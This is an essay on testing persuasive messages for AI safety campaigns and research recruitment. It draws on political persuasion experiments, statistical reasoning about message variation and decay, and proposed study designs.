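Most studies of AI framings record what people say within minutes of reading a message. A campaign for safety tests needs support to last until legislators vote, and a recruiter needs someone to change jobs. Research on political persuasion is older and much more extensive than research on AI messages, so it offers some guidance on how much of an effect measured in a survey lasts or leads to action.

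### Can experienced campaigners predict what works?

Campaigners need to test their messages because experience mostly doesn't help them choose the persuasive ones, according to Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*. They collected 172 short texts that people had used to argue for or against 21 policies, such as legalising marijuana and cancelling student debt. They randomly assigned 23,167 people either to read messages on three of the issues or to read none, and compared the groups' opinions to estimate how much each message changed people's views.

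The researchers then asked 1,524 people who work in politics and 21,247 members of the public to predict those effects. Both groups did barely better than chance. The public overestimated how well messages worked, but after the researchers allowed for this, the professionals' predictions were not meaningfully better than the public's. Issue experts and highly experienced practitioners did no better. Cosmos' *No-one is good at judging spin* reports that 65% of the professionals had worked in politics for more than a decade, and Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) reports that 91% had helped to develop messages.

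Part of the problem may be noise in the results they were trying to predict. The experiment produced 67,215 answers, including the control group's, or fewer than 400 per message. Each message's estimated effect is therefore rough, and even a perfect forecaster would sometimes have looked wrong. But the noise made the task equally hard for the professionals and the public, so it does little to excuse the professionals' performance.

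Experts did better in other forecasting studies. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 academics, practitioners and laypeople predicted how seven messages encouraging Americans to wear masks would compare with a baseline message. The academics and practitioners were more accurate than the laypeople, although all three groups overestimated the effects. *Academics are more specific and practitioners more sensitive* found that practitioners identified more of the interventions that worked, while academics identified more of those that failed. A campaign could use both kinds of expert to shortlist messages, but it would still have to test the shortlisted messages.

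The argument over AI framings has relied heavily on this kind of judgement, and most of the bets on the Rethink Priorities results were wrong. A campaigner who is confident that parents will respond to a message about chatbots, or legislators to one about extinction, has reason to test that message.

### What political campaigns learn from testing

Campaigns have begun to run such tests themselves. In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analysed 146 experiments by Democratic and other left-leaning US campaigns in 2018 and 2020. The campaigns used a company called Swayable to test 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people before running them. Several of the researchers worked for Swayable, but the company gave the team its complete archive, so no one could leave out the advertisements that failed.

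The table shows how much a single advertisement changed people's stated likelihood of voting for a candidate, on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column gives the estimated standard deviation of the advertisements' true effects, after removing variation due to limited sample sizes.

| Elections | Average effect | Variation between advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, below presidential level | 2.3 points | 1.4 points |
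| 2020, below presidential level | 1.2 points | 0.5 points |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 points | 0.3 points |

Advertisements have small effects, but they are commonly 50% more or less effective than average, and that difference could decide a close election when millions of people see them. In the researchers' simulations, campaigns benefited from spending more than 10% of their media budget on testing.

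Finding out what the good advertisements had in common was much harder. Research assistants recorded features of each one, such as whether it was positive or negative, who delivered the message, which emotions it aimed at and whether it gave new facts. The team then checked whether any of these features were associated with larger effects. Only one of 39 comparisons gave a statistically significant result in the same direction in more than one set of elections and no conflicting result. "Pushier" advertisements, which told viewers more bluntly what to think, made people like the candidate more in both sets of 2020 elections. They did not have a consistent effect on voting, and pushiness was among the features on which the assistants agreed least.

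An AI framing is a message feature, like a negative tone or an appeal to anger in an election advertisement. If those features don't reliably make an advertisement work, we should not assume that mentioning children or extinction reliably makes an AI message work. We should also be cautious about the British trial in which anger was the only emotion that predicted action on AI. A feature that matters in one test may not matter in the next, as happened with several advertisement features between 2018 and 2020.

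The smallest effects in the table are for presidential candidates, about whom most voters had already made up their minds. Extinction messages may likewise change fewer minds now than they did in 2022. Familiarity can't be the only cause, though, because the effects for lesser-known candidates also halved between 2018 and 2020.

### Small differences that change direction

Election advertisements differ in many ways at once, but many other experiments compare two versions of a message that differ in only one, such as whether the message tells a story, describes an identifiable victim, uses vivid language or makes a threat sound severe. Across 1,149 of these studies, covering 30 such choices, the average difference between the better and worse versions was typically about *r* = 0.10, or roughly 0.2 standard deviations.

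These figures compare one message with another. Both versions might persuade people well, and the difference between them would still be small.

Averages also don't show how much the difference varies from one study to the next. A campaigner needs a prediction interval, which shows where the next study's result will probably fall, rather than a confidence interval, which shows where the average probably lies. For a typical choice, the 95% prediction interval runs from −0.16 to 0.37. If the results follow a bell curve around the middle of that range, the version that does better on average will do worse about one time in five. For 28 of the 30 choices, the interval includes results in both directions.

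Specifying the circumstances, such as print or a particular audience, does little to help predict what works. When researchers specified two conditions at once, 211 of 214 prediction intervals still included results in both directions.

This matters for two findings about AI. Vivid stories with an identifiable victim raised concern more than other stories about AI harms, and messages about children did well in the American forced-choice test. Both results may be right, but vividness and identifiable victims are among the 30 choices, and neither reliably makes messages more persuasive across other subjects. Adding a named child to a campaign leaflet probably improves it slightly, but may make it worse.

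### How many messages does a framing need?

Suppose a study shows one group a message about extinction and another a message about jobs, and the jobs message performs better. The difference may come from the particular messages rather than their framings, since the extinction message could have been a poor example of its kind, or the jobs message an unusually good one.

Some invented numbers show how serious this is. Suppose extinction messages raise support for safety tests by 4 percentage points on average, and jobs messages do about the same. Individual messages vary around the average with a standard deviation of 2 points, or half the average effect, as in the election advertisements. If a study uses *k* messages from each framing and *N* people per framing, the standard error of the difference between the framings is:

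> √(2 × 2² / *k* + 2 × 50² / *N*)

The first part comes from the choice of messages and the second from the choice of people. The second part uses 50 points as the standard deviation of a yes-or-no answer when about half of people say yes. The margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error.

| Messages per framing | Margin of error with 5,000 people per framing | Margin of error with unlimited people |
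|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9 points | 5.5 points |
| 3 | 3.8 points | 3.2 points |
| 10 | 2.6 points | 1.8 points |
| 20 | 2.3 points | 1.2 points |

With one message per framing, recruiting the whole country would barely help, because the margin of error would still be larger than the average effect of the messages. A study with three messages per framing and 5,000 people would be more informative.

Suppose jobs messages are better by one point on average. With one message of each kind and unlimited respondents, the extinction message would still do better 36% of the time. With 20 messages of each kind, the extinction messages would do better on average about 6% of the time.

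AI messages could vary more or less than election advertisements do, which would change the number of messages needed. But the existing studies are near the top of the table. Roniger wrote one article for each tone, Rethink Priorities used one description of longtermism in its 2024 studies, and Trippenbach and colleagues tested three sentences per theme.

A campaign that only has to choose between two finished leaflets can test both and print the winner despite these problems. The problems matter when a leaflet about jobs wins and the campaign concludes that its next ten should also be about jobs.

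According to *Message Generalizations That Support Evidence-Based Persuasive Message Design*, researchers who want to support a general claim of that kind should repeat randomised trials that vary the feature in question, report the size and uncertainty of the effects instead of only whether they are significant, and combine the results with a random-effects analysis. This analysis treats the messages as a sample from the many that someone could have written, so it produces wider and more realistic margins of error.

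Writing 20 good messages for each framing used to be slow. Argyle and colleagues (2025) suggest having language models produce many variations of an argument in a consistent tone, style and format, so that researchers can separate the effect of the feature they are studying from that of accidental features of a particular text. But 20 texts from one model may differ only in wording. It would be safer to have people from different organisations write the arguments and have the model even out their length and tone.

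### Ratings, intentions and behaviour

Testing more messages won't help if the test measures the wrong thing. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* notes that people often have a higher opinion of more persuasive messages, but that raising their opinion of a message does not necessarily change their attitudes.

Messages from early in the Covid-19 pandemic illustrate the gap. In two preliminary studies for *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors*, people rated many short messages, several of them as significantly more persuasive than a control message. The researchers then showed different messages to different people and asked whether they intended to follow public health guidelines. All four messages tested this way raised intentions compared with no message, but none consistently beat a standard public health notice. A message appealing to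 reciprocity looked better in one study, but its advantage was no longer significant when it was tested about two weeks later under nearly identical conditions.

AI campaigners should seriously consider the standard notice as an alternative to framed messages. A plain sentence such as "AI companies should have to pass an independent safety test" may produce most of a message's effect, whichever reason follows it. Studies can't detect this if they compare framings only with one another, as the MaxDiff survey does, or if their control group reads nothing.

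Hoeken (2019) also reviewed meta-analyses of persuasion and found that changing people's intentions does not automatically change their behaviour by a similar amount. The British trial's measure of willingness to act and the American survey's question about which messages would make people act could therefore both overstate what a campaign would achieve. For example, a framing might make people more willing to sign a petition but have little effect on whether they sign if they have to find it themselves.

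### Opponents and the passage of time

Survey respondents usually read one side of an argument. Outside a survey, AI companies, politicians and sceptical academics will answer it.

In experiments published in 2007, on subjects such as limits on urban growth, the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman found that when people heard competing arguments, the one they thought stronger tended to prevail, even if they heard the weaker one more often. A weak argument could also backfire when people heard it next to a strong reply. The AI message that does best in a one-sided survey may therefore not do best in a public dispute, and a campaign would want to know which message still persuades people after they hear the reply. Opponents can answer "AI could kill everyone" by calling it science fiction, and "AI will take your job" by saying that new jobs will replace the old ones.

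Opponents could also reply that the remedy won't work. *Communicating the effectiveness and ineffectiveness of government policies*, a systematic review, found that evidence that a policy doesn't work reduces public support by about as much as evidence that it works increases it. Roniger's readers supported a federal agency more when they believed that regulation would succeed. Opponents of safety tests can therefore accept the danger and argue that the tests would be useless, and a campaign that has talked only about the danger will have no answer.

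The effects of messages also fade with time. In 2006, Alan Gerber and colleagues worked with the campaign of Rick Perry, the governor of Texas, to randomise when television advertisements began in different parts of the state. The advertisements raised his support considerably, but most of the increase disappeared within a week or two. The research on newspaper opinion pieces that the Existential Risk Observatory cited suggests that the effects of articles may last longer. Chong and Druckman also found that when people heard competing messages some time apart, the later one usually had more influence because the earlier one had faded.

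Two framings might fade at different speeds. Suppose an extinction message raises support for safety tests by 6 points and loses half of its effect every week, while a message about children raises support by 3 points and loses half every four weeks. The two would be about level after ten days, and after four weeks the extinction message would add only 0.4 points and the message about children 1.5. In this example, the message that does best in an immediate survey is the better choice for a petition that people can sign on the spot, but the worse one for a vote in a month's time. It is unknown whether either pattern is true for AI.

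### How a less popular message can recruit more people

A field recruits from the few people who respond strongly to a message, so the message with the best average rating may not recruit the most people.

| | Jobs message | Extinction message |
|---|---|---|
| Students who like it | 7,000 | 4,000 |
| Students it moves strongly | 50 | 300 |
| Applications to a research training programme | 10 | 60 |
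| New AI safety researchers | 2 | 12 |

The extinction message recruits six times as many researchers, although 3,000 fewer students like it.

This can happen even without a distinct group of enthusiasts, because a slightly wider spread of reactions can increase the number of very strong ones more than a higher average does. Suppose students' reactions to each message follow a bell curve, and a student changes career only if the reaction is at least three standard deviations above the average for the jobs message. About 13 of the 10,000 students who read that message will reach that threshold. If the average reaction to the extinction message is 0.3 standard deviations lower but the reactions are 30% more spread out, about 56 students will reach it.

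The students who hated the extinction message may avoid the subject for good or tell their friends it is absurd, and a few of them will become professors or civil servants. The recruiter also needs to know what the enthusiasts do next, because someone convinced of AI's power by the message might join a company racing to build it, which is the reaction MacAskill feared.

Recruiters may not have to use the same message for everyone. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues combined 702 experiments, with 206,482 participants, on messages matched to the audience's motives, such as their goals, needs or values. Matching increased persuasion by an average of *r* = 0.20, about twice the typical difference between two versions of a message. This average combines effects on attitudes, intentions and behaviour, so it doesn't show how much matching changes careers. But it suggests that longtermist messages, which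 bore or puzzle most people, might persuade the quarter or so of Americans who already care strongly about the far future. Such people are probably easier to find in a philosophy society than among the general public.

### What researchers think of the arguments

People who could do AI safety research are a small and unusual group, and surveys of the general public include few of them. In 2022, Vael Gates and Collin Burns showed introductory readings and talks on AI safety to 28 machine-learning researchers who had all published at leading conferences. The researchers rated how much they liked and agreed with each item, and how informative it was.

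They preferred more technical, less philosophical material written for machine-learning researchers, usually by other machine-learning researchers. Their favorite was a series of posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, on how AI systems change as they grow. Joe Carlsmith's long philosophical argument that AI could seek power and cause an existential catastrophe came last.

The items differed in author, length, format and technical detail as well as in how much they said about extinction, so the extinction framing may not explain the result. Steinhardt's posts also argue that future AI could be dangerous. Specialists may dislike hearing about extinction, but the result fits at least as well with them wanting a concrete account of how things could go wrong, from someone who knows the field.

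Average ratings from 28 people also can't identify the best recruiting material. If one researcher in 50 would change direction after reading Carlsmith, a sample of this size would have a 57% chance of including no such researcher. The study still shows recruiters that introductions people in the AI safety community admire may not impress the people they want to hire.

### Why the people who joined are a misleading sample

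Asking people who already work on AI safety what drew them in is a poor way to find out which message recruits best, because it leaves out everyone who heard a message and didn't join.

Suppose 100,000 people have heard the longtermist argument and 100 of them joined the field, while 10,000 have heard the extinction argument and 50 of them joined. In a survey of these 150 recruits, two-thirds would credit longtermism, even though the extinction argument recruited one in 200 listeners, compared with one in 1,000 for the longtermist argument. Longtermism would lead in the survey because effective altruists spent years telling people about it, so more people had heard it.

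Even a correct recruitment rate would leave out the people a message put off. Two messages could each recruit 50 people out of 10,000, but the first might leave the rest indifferent while the second makes 2,000 of them hostile. Those 2,000 won't be in a survey of the field, and they are unlikely to answer an invitation from an AI safety organisation.

People may also misremember why they joined. After five years among colleagues who talk about extinction, they may give extinction as their reason, whatever they were thinking at the time. Asking them how a message changed their minds has the same weakness as asking survey respondents whether a warning made them more worried. Application forms can avoid some of this problem if they record people's reasons before they join and the organisation keeps rejected applicants' forms, but they still miss everyone who never applied.

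### Counting what people do

Recording what people do avoids the problem of self-report. Researchers did this with the petition in the British trial and the donations after MacAskill's lecture, but both actions were easy, and the researchers presented them directly to people already taking part in a study.

The advertisement test that Rethink Priorities planned would come closer to measuring recruitment, although joining a mailing list is a much smaller step than changing jobs. Running the advertisements on social media would let researchers count clicks and sign-ups among people who don't know they are in a study. But the platforms' software tends to show each advertisement to people who are likely to click on it. It might show the message about children mostly to parents and the one about extinction mostly to people who like science fiction, so a simple comparison of sign-ups couldn't separate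 the effect of the message from differences between the audiences. An organisation with its own mailing list can avoid this by randomly assigning the people on it to different messages, and a large campaign could do the same with whole towns.

### A study that could settle the matter

A better study would begin by having twenty writers, including supporters of each framing, each write four appeals for the same law on safety tests, for a total of 80 messages. One appeal would describe only the policy, and the other three would add, respectively, a near-term harm, the danger of extinction and the effects on future generations. Each writer would keep the length, tone and speaker the same across all four. Researchers could then compare the framings within each writer's set, where the writer's skill would strengthen all four appeals.

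Each participant would read one randomly chosen message and then have the chance to email their representative about the law. The researchers would count the emails sent and ask participants how concerned they are and how much they support the law, to see whether a message that raises one of these measures also raises the others.

Because few people will write to a politician, the study has to be large. If 2% of people write after one framing and 3% after another, the researchers need about 3,800 people per framing for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more to allow for variation between messages. Four framings would take well over 15,000 people, more than Hoes and Gilardi recruited but far fewer than the political campaigns in the Swayable archive tested.

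A few days later, a random half of the participants would read a reply from an opponent of the law. After a month, everyone would take a seemingly unrelated survey about several policies, including safety tests, and get another chance to write. The researchers would need to track who dropped out, because people who disliked a message may be less willing to answer again.

The results should include a prediction interval as well as an average. Suppose extinction messages produce on average one more email per 100 people than messages about children, but the prediction interval for the next pair of messages runs from three fewer to five more. A campaign would then gain more from testing its own messages than from adopting a rule about which danger to mention. If the interval ran from 0.5 to 1.5 more emails, the rule would be worth following.

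Recruitment needs a separate study with a different audience. Researchers could send the messages to students of computer science and related subjects, with an invitation to apply for a course on AI safety. If one framing led one student in 1,000 to apply and another led two, detecting the difference would take about 23,500 students per framing. Students at the same university talk to each other, so researchers might have to send everyone at a university the same framing, which would require even more students.

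The researchers would first count applications. A year later, they could check who finished the course, who went on to work on AI safety and who took a job building more powerful AI. They should also ask a random sample of the students who never applied whether they would consider the field in future. Those answers would show whether a message that recruited more people also put off many others.
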